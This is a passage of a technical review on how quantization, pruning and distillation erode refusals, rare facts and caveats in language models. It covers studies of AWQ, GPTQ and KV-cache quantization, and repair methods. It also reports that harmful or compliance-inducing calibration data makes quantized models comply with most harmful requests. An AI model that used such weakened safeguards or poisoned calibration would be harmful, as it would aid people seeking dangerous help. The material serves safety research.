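Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions met the rule, compared with none of the 22 GGUF versions from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M. The digit in a GGUF name is roughly the number of bits per weight. Refusals in those 22 versions, as counted by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points. Q4_K_M uses about as many bits as AWQ and GPTQ, so the number of bits can't fully explain the difference. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals under AWQ and GPTQ, a failure that an ordinary quality check would catch.

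The largest effects may not come from quantization alone, because rounding a small model's weights to 4 bits should not raise its BERTScore by 8 points. The GGUF versions ran in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in other software, and differences in how these programs format prompts could affect both quality and refusals.

The size of the loss also depends on how one counts refusals. Kadadekar used both phrase matching and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, and the two counts differed by 65 points for Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M. The refusal figures in the table seem to come from phrase matching, which can miss refusals with unfamiliar wording. By the judge's count, the largest change under GPTQ is 51 points, not 68, and the largest at Q3_K_S is 8, which would remove Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S from the list. Both methods show large losses under AWQ and GPTQ.

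As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten combinations changed category. This agreement makes an error specific to Gemma less likely, but two automated judges can make the same mistakes, and no human checked the labels.

Kadadekar also correlated every quality metric with every safety metric within each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. But about 97% of pairings would be mixed like this even if a coin toss decided each of the six signs. The result is consistent with quality being a poor predictor of safety within a model, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly differs in direction between model families.

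Four internal measurements failed to distinguish the dangerous combinations from the safe ones. The "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, barely changed in any quantized model measured (cosine similarity above 0.97). Neither the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in its calibration distinguished the two groups. Neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, but this was true in both safe and dangerous combinations.

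The wording of refusals was more informative. Refusals from dangerous combinations tended to be longer and to open in more varied ways. An index of four such features flagged all ten dangerous combinations and left 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar tuned the index on these same versions, and computing it still requires running harmful prompts.

The audit has one author and tests only small models on single English prompts. It also leaves out perplexity, so it cannot show whether the most common average would have revealed the loss of refusals.

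### Perplexity and refusals side by side

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, did measure perplexity. They quantized the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them, and left the weights unchanged. They tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each cell of the table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, then the refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set.

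| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.22; 63.1% | 5.22; 63.3% | 5.37; 61.9% | 7.04; 63.5% | 138; 17.7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 5.30; 91.9% | 5.30; 91.5% | 5.45; 88.5% | 6.66; 74.6% | 225; 16.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.86; 93.8% | 6.86; 94.2% | 7.50; 91.9% | 62.1; 47.7% | 94,349; 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43; 93.1% | 6.43; 92.9% | 7.18; 94.4% | 31.0; 96.3% | 1,634; 40.6% |
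| Gemma 2 9B | 7.73; 99.0% | 7.74; 99.0% | 7.85; 98.8% | 11.7; 98.3% | 2,589; 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.52; 99.0% | 6.90; 99.0% | 44,985; 10.0% | 69,767; 19.4% | 52,878; 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.71; 98.8% | 3.71; 99.0% | 4.09; 99.0% | 13.5; 98.1% | 9,941; 1.5% |

Across the 11 models Xu and colleagues tested, whenever quantization lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench by more than 20 points, perplexity rose to almost five times its original value or more. An operator monitoring perplexity would have rejected every one of those settings. These results mostly contradict the paper's conclusion that quantization can destroy refusals without any sign of it in perplexity.

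Perplexity was still a poor guide to how many refusals a model had lost. At 3 bits, Llama's perplexity was nearly five times the original, but its refusal rate was slightly higher. Yi's perplexity rose by only 26%, but its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points.

Their main example of a silent failure is Mistral 7B at 4 bits, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by 3%. The 15.2% counts only the requests that the original model refused and the quantized model answered, about 50 in all. The quantized model also refused about 44 requests that the original had answered, so the overall refusal rate barely changed. These are the flips that Dutta and colleagues described, and the original model refused only 63% of the requests and was presumably about as likely to answer as to refuse many of them. The quantized model answers any dangerous request among the 50, but neither perplexity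 nor the refusal rate reflects that change.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are harder to interpret. Its perplexity was near 45,000, so its output should be close to gibberish, and on another test the 4-bit version refused 97% of harmless prompts. Yet two people who labeled a sample of its answers, counting garbled ones as refusals, judged that 90.5% of refusals had been lost, almost exactly the classifier's figure. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the same model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one, compared with 0.2% under the simulated 8-bit rounding.

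Xu and colleagues trace the losses to outliers. A few channels (components of the key and value vectors) have a much wider range than the others, and when all channels share one spacing, the widest channel sets it. If the information that leads to a refusal sits in narrow channels, that spacing is too coarse to preserve it. They tested this by giving every channel its own spacing in each model's most sensitive layer. This prevented all the lost refusals in Gemma and 54.5% in Qwen, which suggests that in Qwen some of the information sits in the outlier channels themselves.

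They also offer a formula for why perplexity might miss the damage. Let α be the average signal energy per dimension in the directions that govern refusal, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding noise is spread evenly, then

SNR(refusal) = α · SNR(all)

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. With α at 0.01, refusals would be 100 times as exposed to noise as the representation as a whole. The formula follows from the definition of α, but they chose values between 0.001 and 0.01 because those would account for the results, so it is a hypothesis about these models more than a finding.

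Keeping the first two layers of Qwen's cache at 16 bits cut lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. In Gemma at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own spacing cut lost refusals from 92.0% to 2.7%. So a quantized model can keep most of its refusals with nearly the same memory if precision is kept in the right places.

### What the calibration data contains

If a reconstruction error doesn't measure the effect on whatever is missing from the calibration text, the choice of text should matter. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the calibration text for two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They used ten ordinary conversations, ten harmful requests with harmful answers, or ten harmless-looking exchanges designed to make the model more compliant.

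Before quantization, Llama complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with the AQLM method, it complied with 18.5% when quantized with ordinary data, 75.5% with the compliance examples and 77.4% with the harmful ones. With QLoRA, the three rates were 42.3%, 83.4% and 85.3%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, ranged from 6.40 to 6.71 across the 4-bit methods, compared with 6.65 for the original model. The quantized model that scored 6.71 complied with 16.9% of harmful requests when quantized with ordinary data.

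Besides rounding, however, these methods train the model on the data, and further training can weaken refusals by itself. The 8-bit results suggest that it did. With ordinary data, AQLM complied with 17.1% at 8 bits and 18.5% at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit version should have complied much less often, because it rounds less.

AWQ involves no such training, and its effect was smaller. Chen and colleagues report 42.4% compliance for Llama with AWQ, but they used altered sampling settings under which the unquantized model already complied 25.1% of the time. Across six such settings, 4-bit AWQ raised compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points.

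Q-resafe repairs the quantized model by giving it and the original the same prompts, then training it to make the original's answer more probable relative to its own. To limit side effects, Q-resafe updates only the weights that matter most to the calibration answers, judged by the size of each weight times its gradient. Updating the top 60% cut compliance with harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours, and updating every weight cut it to 1.6% in 2.1 GPU-hours. The prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the repair didn't depend on a set of dangerous requests.

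### Lost refusals and failed answers

Quantization may simply expose a weakness that was there already. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that small random changes to a model's weights or internal activity can also substantially weaken its safety behavior. They measure this fragility as the average rise in the safety-training loss f when noise v of size ρ disturbs the weights θ:

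Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Ordinary training minimizes only f(θ), the loss at the current weights, so it can stop at a point where the model refuses well but small weight changes in many directions would undo this. Liu and colleagues add a short second stage that also lowers the loss at randomly perturbed weights. On this account, the weakness originates in safety training, and rounding is one of many perturbations that can expose it. Minimizing reconstruction error may still allow too much noise in the weights that refusals depend on, but a drop in refusals after quantization does not by itself show that the quantization objective caused the drop.

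Model size matters too, though the evidence is patchy. In the KV-cache study, every model with at least 24 billion parameters except Mixtral lost at most 1.8% of its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits, and Qwen2.5 72B lost far fewer than the 7B model in its family. But Gemma 2 9B did as well at 4 bits as any of the larger models. Kadadekar's worst results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and may not apply to today's leading systems, which are far larger.

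A refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tried two jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the responses were on a six-point scale. Compression often seemed to make the models safer. With SnapKV, which discards parts of the KV cache, an 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score on one jailbreak fell from 2.92 to 0.78.

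But its score on a mathematics competition also fell, from 46.7% to 20.0%. When Yang and colleagues separated refusals from failed attempts, they found that compression rarely increased refusals. The models still tried to comply but produced broken or useless answers. Under cache compression, refusals fell while failed attempts rose sharply.

Quantization changed these models much less, and not in a consistent direction. With GPTQ, the 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score rose from 2.92 to 3.54 on one jailbreak and fell from 0.70 to 0.10 on the other. Calibrating on worked mathematics instead of general web text improved competition scores by about a point but did not change the pattern of failed attempts. In ordinary chat models, GPTQ raised the rate of failed attempts by only 2 to 3 points on most tests.

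A lower harm score may mean only that the model has become less competent. When a quantized 1-billion-parameter model stops refusing, its answers may also be too poor to help anyone do harm. Kadadekar's refusal counts don't distinguish useful answers from useless ones. A good test would count refusals, failed attempts and usable harmful answers separately.

### Putting alignment into the loss

The most direct test of the objective is to change it and keep everything else the same. Wee and colleagues did this with a loss that compares the quantized model Q with two others: the fine-tuned chat model FT, which has learned to refuse, and the pretrained model PT that it grew out of. Their contrastive alignment loss is

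L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

averaged over the calibration data. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. The first divergence covers only the chat model's 500 most probable tokens, and the second only the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

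The effect is easiest to see in the version without these limits. Apart from a constant, it equals

L = −Σ [p_FT(y) − α p_PT(y)] ln p_Q(y)

Wee and colleagues set α = 0.75. If the chat model and the pretrained model both give a token a probability of 0.99, its weight in the loss is about 0.25. If the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 and the pretrained model gives it 0.01, the weight is about 0.98. The loss therefore gives a token that the model learned to predict during fine-tuning about four times the weight of one that it already predicted before.

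The formula also allows the loss to fall without limit. Where the pretrained model strongly preferred a token that the chat model avoids, the weight is negative, so the loss keeps falling as the quantized model's probability for that token approaches zero. This probably explains why perplexity reached about 69,000 in the unrestricted version with α set to 1. With the 500-token limits, it stayed at 8.43.

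They compared four losses on Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations, and kept the rest of the procedure the same, including the WikiText-2 calibration samples.

| Loss | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, not quantized | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| KL divergence, top tokens | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
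| Contrastive | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The contrastive loss had the worst perplexity of the four but the best safety score, and it roughly halved the drop in safety caused by quantization. It is still an average over ordinary text, so the drop came partly from which errors the average counted, not from averaging alone.

The gain is modest and somewhat uncertain. As α rose from 0.1 to 1, the safety score went 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0, so the chosen setting may have scored highest partly by chance. The method beat the best existing one by 2.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2 7B. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can answer those well and still comply with a dangerous request. Wee and colleagues tested compliance separately on Qwen2 7B, where their method also resisted harmful requests better than the alternatives.

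Among the existing quantization methods, lower perplexity went with better safety, although Wee and colleagues describe the two as decoupled. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four strongest methods had perplexities of 9.22, 8.81, 8.57 and 8.29 and safety scores of 51.6, 54.8, 54.9 and 57.5, respectively. Perplexity is a bad guide to safety when comparing the two unquantized models. The pretrained model has a lower perplexity than the chat model, 6.14 against 7.23, but its safety score is 12 points lower.

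## Whether compression erases rare knowledge first

The idea that compression worsens performance on rare cases while preserving the average is older than today's chatbots. It spread through two studies of image classifiers, which dealt mostly with pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Tests of language models' factual knowledge have since given conflicting results, partly because "rare" and "lost more" can each mean several things.

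### Pruned image classifiers

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the weights nearest zero to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers this way in stages during training, removing between 30% and 90% of the weights. Networks trained identically from different random starts disagree on some images, so the researchers trained 30 networks at every pruning level. For each image, they compared the most common label among the 30 unpruned networks with that among the 30 pruned ones. They counted the image as affected if the two labels differed, whether or not either was right.

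The table gives their results on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. A class counts as changed if its accuracy moved significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Network | Accuracy | Classes changed | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
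| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The 16-bit row gives a rough estimate of how many classes appear affected by chance, since rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass by chance. The evidence at 30% pruning is therefore weak, but at 90% the damage to particular classes is far beyond chance.

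The affected images were distinguished more by difficulty than by rarity. Unpruned networks labeled only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a sample of 1,230 images, 85 people found wrong or inadequate labels on 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images look like the narrow-margin cases that Dutta and colleagues found in quantized language models.

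In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

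However, a false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the classifier labels blond, and such men are common in the data. The rate also rose only from 0.93% to about 1.39%. The relevant number for blond men, the rare group, is the share the classifier missed, which rose from 62.7% to about 67.9%. The share of blond women missed rose from 19.1% to about 26.8%. Women lost more in percentage points, but the pruned classifier found about 90% as many blond women as before and only 86% as many blond men. Which group lost more therefore depends on the measure, and the work on facts has the same problem.

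### Popular facts lose a larger share

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 quantization and pruning methods. Some of the pruning methods use calibration text as well as the weights. Wanda, for instance, gives each weight w the score

S = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured over the calibration text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, much as GPTQ does. ShortGPT removes whole layers, starting with those that change their input least. Wu and colleagues did not retrain any model after pruning it.

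Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. They sorted the questions by the Wikipedia page views of the subject and divided them into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail. For each group g they computed the retention rate r_g, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before, and compared it with the retention rate r over all questions:

RS_g = (r_g − r) × 100

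RS is the relative retention shift, in percentage points. A positive value means the group kept more of its original accuracy than the model did overall. The numbers in this example are invented, but the starting accuracies resemble Llama's.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Retention | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 450 of 1,000 | 315 | 70% | −3.8 |
| Middle | 180 of 1,000 | 126 | 70% | −3.8 |
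| Tail | 150 of 1,000 | 135 | 90% | +16.2 |
| All | 780 of 3,000 | 576 | 73.8% | 0 |

The compressed model still does best on head questions, but it loses 30% of its correct answers on them, compared with 10% on tail questions. The head group's share of all correct answers shifts only slightly because the group supplies most of them, so the overall retention rate stays close to the head group's rate.

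The real results followed this pattern and contradicted the simple hypothesis. The tail's shift was positive in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, and it exceeded the head's in 104. With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, all shifts were within 5.3 points of zero. When Wanda and SparseGPT removed weights in fixed patterns, such as two out of every four, the tail's shift ranged from +22.7 to +39.5 and the head's from −3.6 to −14.4.

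### Lost answers and confident errors

Wu and colleagues also counted the questions that the original model answered correctly and the compressed one got wrong. Their formula divides this count by all questions in the group, but they describe the result in the text as a share of previously correct answers. The text must be right, because they report loss rates as high as 99.4%. Llama originally answered 26.0% of PopQA correctly, so a loss rate over all questions could not exceed 26%.

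On this reading, Llama lost 22.3% of its correct answers under 4-bit GPTQ, 22.6% when Wanda removed 30% of the weights and 35.0% when ShortGPT removed 5% of the layers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 19%, 30% and 39%, which is more than the minimal damage that the paper says standard metrics suggest in these settings. But perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the loss. Llama's perplexity was 8.45 with both 4-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AQLM, yet AQLM lost 56.5% of the correct answers, about two and a half times as many as GPTQ.

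The compressed models gave many of the new wrong answers with moderate confidence. For an answer of T tokens, Wu and colleagues define confidence as

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

This confidence score is one divided by the answer's perplexity, so, like perplexity, it dilutes the effect of a single doubtful token. A four-token name whose first token has a probability of 0.1 and whose other tokens are near certain scores 0.56. The scores were then rescaled to match actual accuracy on a fifth of the questions. Under 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in its new errors was 0.50 for tail questions and 0.60 for head questions, so a user could not pick out the lost facts by looking for low confidence. These errors don't show that the model was overconfident, because after the rescaling about half of all answers with a confidence of 0.5 should be wrong.

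### Biases that cancel

An average can also stay still because two groups move in opposite directions. The WinoBias test pairs occupations with pronouns and measures how often a model prefers the stereotypical pairing. If men's and women's examples have shares w_m and w_f, the change in the overall bias score B is

ΔB = w_m ΔB_m + w_f ΔB_f

With 3-bit OmniQuant, Llama's stereotypical preference rose by about 6 points on the male examples and fell by about 4 on the female ones, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. Removing 15% of the layers with ShortGPT raised it by about 7 points on the male examples and lowered it by about 9 on the female ones. A drift towards "he" in every sentence could produce this pattern.

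Changes in individual answers can also cancel out. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) describes an earlier study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score did not change.

The most striking figures for single occupations call for more caution. Llama's preference for the stereotype about secretaries fell by 53 points under one SparseGPT setting, while the overall score fell by 2. Wu and colleagues selected this example as the largest of a great many changes, and judging by the percentages, it appears to be based on only 32 sentences.

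### Guesses and lucky gains

The tail's high retention on PopQA may partly reflect its low starting accuracy. Some questions are guessable, such as those about a person's occupation or a song's genre. Suppose that correct guesses add 10 percentage points of accuracy in every group, both before and after compression, and that the model forgets 30% of the facts it had recalled. A head group that starts at 45% accuracy falls to 34.5%, retaining 77% of its accuracy. A tail group that starts at 15% falls to 13.5%, retaining 90%. The tail looks more robust, although the model forgot the same share of facts in both groups.

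Retention also counts questions that the model got wrong before compression and right afterwards. Under 2-bit AQLM, Llama lost 59.2% of its correct answers. That loss alone would have left its accuracy at 10.6%, but it scored 12.3%, so about one in seven of its correct answers after compression was new. If such gains were spread evenly across the groups, they would add more than 11 points to the retention of a group that started at 15% accuracy, but less than 4 points to one that started at 45%. The scoring probably contributes to these gains, because it accepts any response that contains a correct answer.

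The loss rate leaves out these gains, and on PopQA it was still higher for head questions in 93 of the 105 combinations. A second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, research papers and general knowledge. There, the tail had a positive retention shift in 93 combinations, but head questions had the higher loss rate in only 48 of 105, about what chance would give. It is therefore unclear whether compressed models generally forget popular facts faster, but these results don't support the claim that rare facts are lost first.

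### Rare subjects and rare answers

PopQA ranks questions by the popularity of their subject, but an obscure subject may have a very common answer. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, separated subject popularity from answer frequency. They damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting neurons, and the other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. For each fact the intact model knew, they recorded how often it survived across all levels of damage and counted how often its answer appears in a large public training corpus.

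Facts with rare answers tended to fail first under all seven kinds of damage, both for capital cities and for short science questions (median rank correlations between frequency and survival of 0.23 to 0.41). Frequency had almost no effect when the answer was a code that the model could copy from the prompt. For capitals, how common the capital's name was predicted survival well when the frequency of the country's name was held constant (0.48 to 0.70, depending on the model), but how common the country's name was did not when the frequency of the capital's name was held constant (−0.22 to 0.18).

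When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one that was more common than the right answer. If compressed models fall back on common answers, they will still get many questions about obscure people right, because "politician" or "United States" is often correct. This could explain the PopQA result, though nobody has sorted PopQA by answer to check. Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the original model knew. This is true of the retention rate but not of the loss rate. Wang and Bagci's own evidence on frequency comes from two tasks with short answers.

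Two other comparisons suggest that rare knowledge is more fragile. Singh and colleagues tested quantized models on the definitions of 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their correct definitions, and all eight of these models lost more of the rare words than of common ones. One output that "dirge" was not a recognized word, then used it in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe." Most models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. Model size may therefore explain why this result differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who tested models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that compressed models kept less of their specialized knowledge about particular characters and people than of their broad academic knowledge, especially after pruning.

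Multiple-choice tests can miss facts that a compressed model can no longer produce unaided. *UniComp* (2026) reports that quantized models keep more than 97% of their scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, but Wang and Bagci found that writing an answer was about 1.4 times as fragile under compression as choosing one from a list.

### Which inputs break at 3 and 4 bits

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantization raised the loss on each of 10,000 web documents, without first defining which documents were rare. They tested several quantization methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Different methods damaged mostly the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors of two methods.

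As a Transformer processes text, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. A small residual stream in the upper layers of the original model predicted which documents quantization would harm most (correlations of about −0.7 to −0.8 in the final layer at 3 bits). A normalization step rescales the vector before the next block of weights uses it, and shrinks a few unusually large components. For documents with a small residual stream, the rescaled vector tended to be larger than for others, so it amplified the rounding errors in the weights, and the errors accumulated from layer to layer.

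The damaged documents covered all 24 topics in the classification Chang and colleagues used and didn't look unusual. With 3-bit GPTQ, the loss rose by an average of 0.30 nats on documents that Llama 3 70B already predicted badly (a loss of 4 or more) and by 1.00 on those it predicted best (a loss of 1 or less). This comparison also depends on the starting loss, because predictions that are already bad have little room to get worse.

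On PopQA, 3-bit versions of Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model lost more than 10 points of accuracy on subjects of medium popularity and lost the least on the most obscure and most famous ones. This is more consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues than it seems, because only 6% of the questions were about subjects more popular than Chang's middle range. A head group containing a third of all questions must therefore consist mostly of less famous subjects.

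### Rare facts and rare behaviors

These studies give strong evidence against relying on averages as metrics. Singh and colleagues found two quantized models whose perplexity had risen by similar amounts, 45% and 48%, but the first had lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second 43.6%. Wang and Bagci used a rule fitted on other models to predict how much content a damaged model had lost, based on either its rise in perplexity or its KL divergence from the original. Both predictions were worse than guessing the average content loss every time.

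The case against averages as objectives is weaker, because the compression objective probably isn't the main reason why some facts disappear before others. What the model learned beforehand seems to matter more. Wang and Bagci found that random damage, which doesn't minimize any objective, removed much the same facts as compression. How well a fact survived random damage predicted how well it survived Wanda (a rank correlation of 0.69), SparseGPT (0.71) and GPTQ (0.58). Still, all three methods can ignore contexts that are missing from the calibration text, and Wu and colleagues pruned with only 16,384 tokens of it. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves, with a layer of two weights, that the rounding with the lower error on calibration data can have the higher error on a new input.

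Training at low precision can delay the learning of rare facts while barely changing the loss. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn a fact as those trained with 16-bit arithmetic, although their final losses differed by only about 0.5%. The most repeated ninth of the biographies supplied half of the biography text, so the loss mostly reflected facts that both models had already learned. But both models minimized the same average loss, so the delay came from the lower precision, mainly through noise in the training updates.

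These findings don't directly apply to refusals, which use common words and may not need to be stored one by one as facts do. Some small quantized models have lost more than half of their refusals, although refusals should be fairly robust if familiar answers survive best. This is possibly because answering a request is far more familiar than refusing it, so a model that falls back on common responses would comply. None of these studies tested that explanation. Refusals are easier to measure than rare facts, because refusal rates usually start high and leave little room for gains by chance.

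## What distillation loses: low-probability tokens and refusals

Quantization and pruning alter a model that has already learned its behavior, whereas a distilled student learns behavior from a teacher, usually a larger model. What it learns depends on the training loss and prompts. Many students are already finished chat models, so distillation can also overwrite their existing behavior. The student could lose an honesty caveat that the teacher gives 6% of the time because of how the loss treats unlikely tokens, and it could lose a refusal because the training prompts never call for one.

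### Forward and reverse KL

At each position in a text, the teacher gives a distribution T over next tokens and the student a distribution S. The usual loss is the KL divergence between them, averaged over positions. It comes in two directions:

Forward KL = Σ T(y) ln [T(y) / S(y)]

Reverse KL = Σ S(y) ln [S(y) / T(y)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student that omits something the teacher does. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes a student for producing what the teacher would not, but adds little to the loss when the student drops something the teacher does only occasionally.

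Suppose at one position the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90, "However" (the start of a caveat) 0.06 and everything else 0.04. A student cuts "However" to 0.001 and gives the difference to "Yes". The forward KL is then 0.19 nats and the reverse KL 0.06. If the student cuts "However" to one in a million, the forward KL rises to 0.60, but the reverse KL stays at 0.06 and would barely change even if the probability fell to zero.

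A lost refusal, by contrast, produces a large divergence in both directions. With the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.99 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student, forward and reverse KL are both about 4.5 nats. Training with reverse KL is therefore much more likely to lose caveats than refusals, as long as the training prompts include some that the teacher refuses.

The direction matters only while the student can't match the teacher or hasn't yet, since both divergences are zero at an exact match. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that once training with forward KL has settled,

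H(S) = H(T) + KL(T‖S)

where H is entropy and all three terms are averages over contexts. A student too small to imitate its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher on average. Ordinary next-token training is a special case, with the text in the role of the teacher. Reverse KL usually lowers the student's entropy. In a toy model it raised entropy when the task became too hard, but Zucchet and Linderman saw no such reversal on average in real language models.

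Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured the narrowing on competition mathematics. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of positions, while a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL had one that high at only 6.8%. When they added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8, the share of problems that students solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Their rule would not protect the caveat in the example, because the teacher's entropy there is below that threshold. It is about 0.4 nats if the last 4% of the probability sits on one token, and below 0.7 if it is spread evenly over a thousand.

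### Whose text the student learns from

Distillation is off-policy when the student trains on text from the teacher or a dataset. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position. Developers often combine on-policy training with reverse KL, but the two choices are independent. Zucchet and Linderman tested them separately and found that the low entropy of on-policy students comes from reverse KL, not the sampling.

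For refusals, on-policy text has an advantage unrelated to entropy. If a teacher always refuses, its answers never show what to do after "Sure, here is". A student that has started to comply generates such text itself, and the teacher's predictions can differ from the student's at every token. A lost refusal might then raise the loss at hundreds of positions, whereas scoring the student on the teacher's own refusal would raise it mainly at one. This depends on the teacher still favoring refusal after a compliant opening.

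Some teachers are available only through a service that returns text without probabilities, so their students must learn from sampled answers. The caveat from the example would appear in about six of every 100 samples. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that students trained on one answer per prompt underestimate the teacher's entropy, and that averaging over several answers reduces the noise in proportion to the number of answers.

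Sharper sampling makes the caveat even rarer. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, which cuts the probability of "However" from 6% to about 0.4% but raises that of a refusal from 99% to 99.99%. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) simulates an extreme version with data in eight clusters. The sharpened teacher produced samples mostly from three of the clusters, and the student learned only those three.

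### Keeping only the top tokens

Vocabularies now range from about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so storing the teacher's full distribution at every position takes a lot of storage. Most developers keep only the k most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published values of k between 10 and 128.

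With k = 2, the teacher in the example keeps "Yes" and "However", whose probabilities rescale to 0.9375 and 0.0625. A student that gives "Yes" 0.75, "However" 0.05 and everything else 0.20 has the same rescaled probabilities, so its loss is zero, although it puts five times as much probability outside the kept set as the teacher does. The full forward KL would be at least 0.11 nats.

With k = 1, the target gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and omits the caveat. If the developer rescales the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's, the single kept token always gets a probability of 1, so the loss is zero for every student and the student learns nothing. If the developer rescales only the teacher's, the loss is −ln S("Yes"), which is lowest for a student that always answers "Yes", so training removes the caveat. A milder form of this effect may explain why Guo and colleagues found that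 students that learned from fewer of the teacher's tokens were worse at predicting unlikely tokens.

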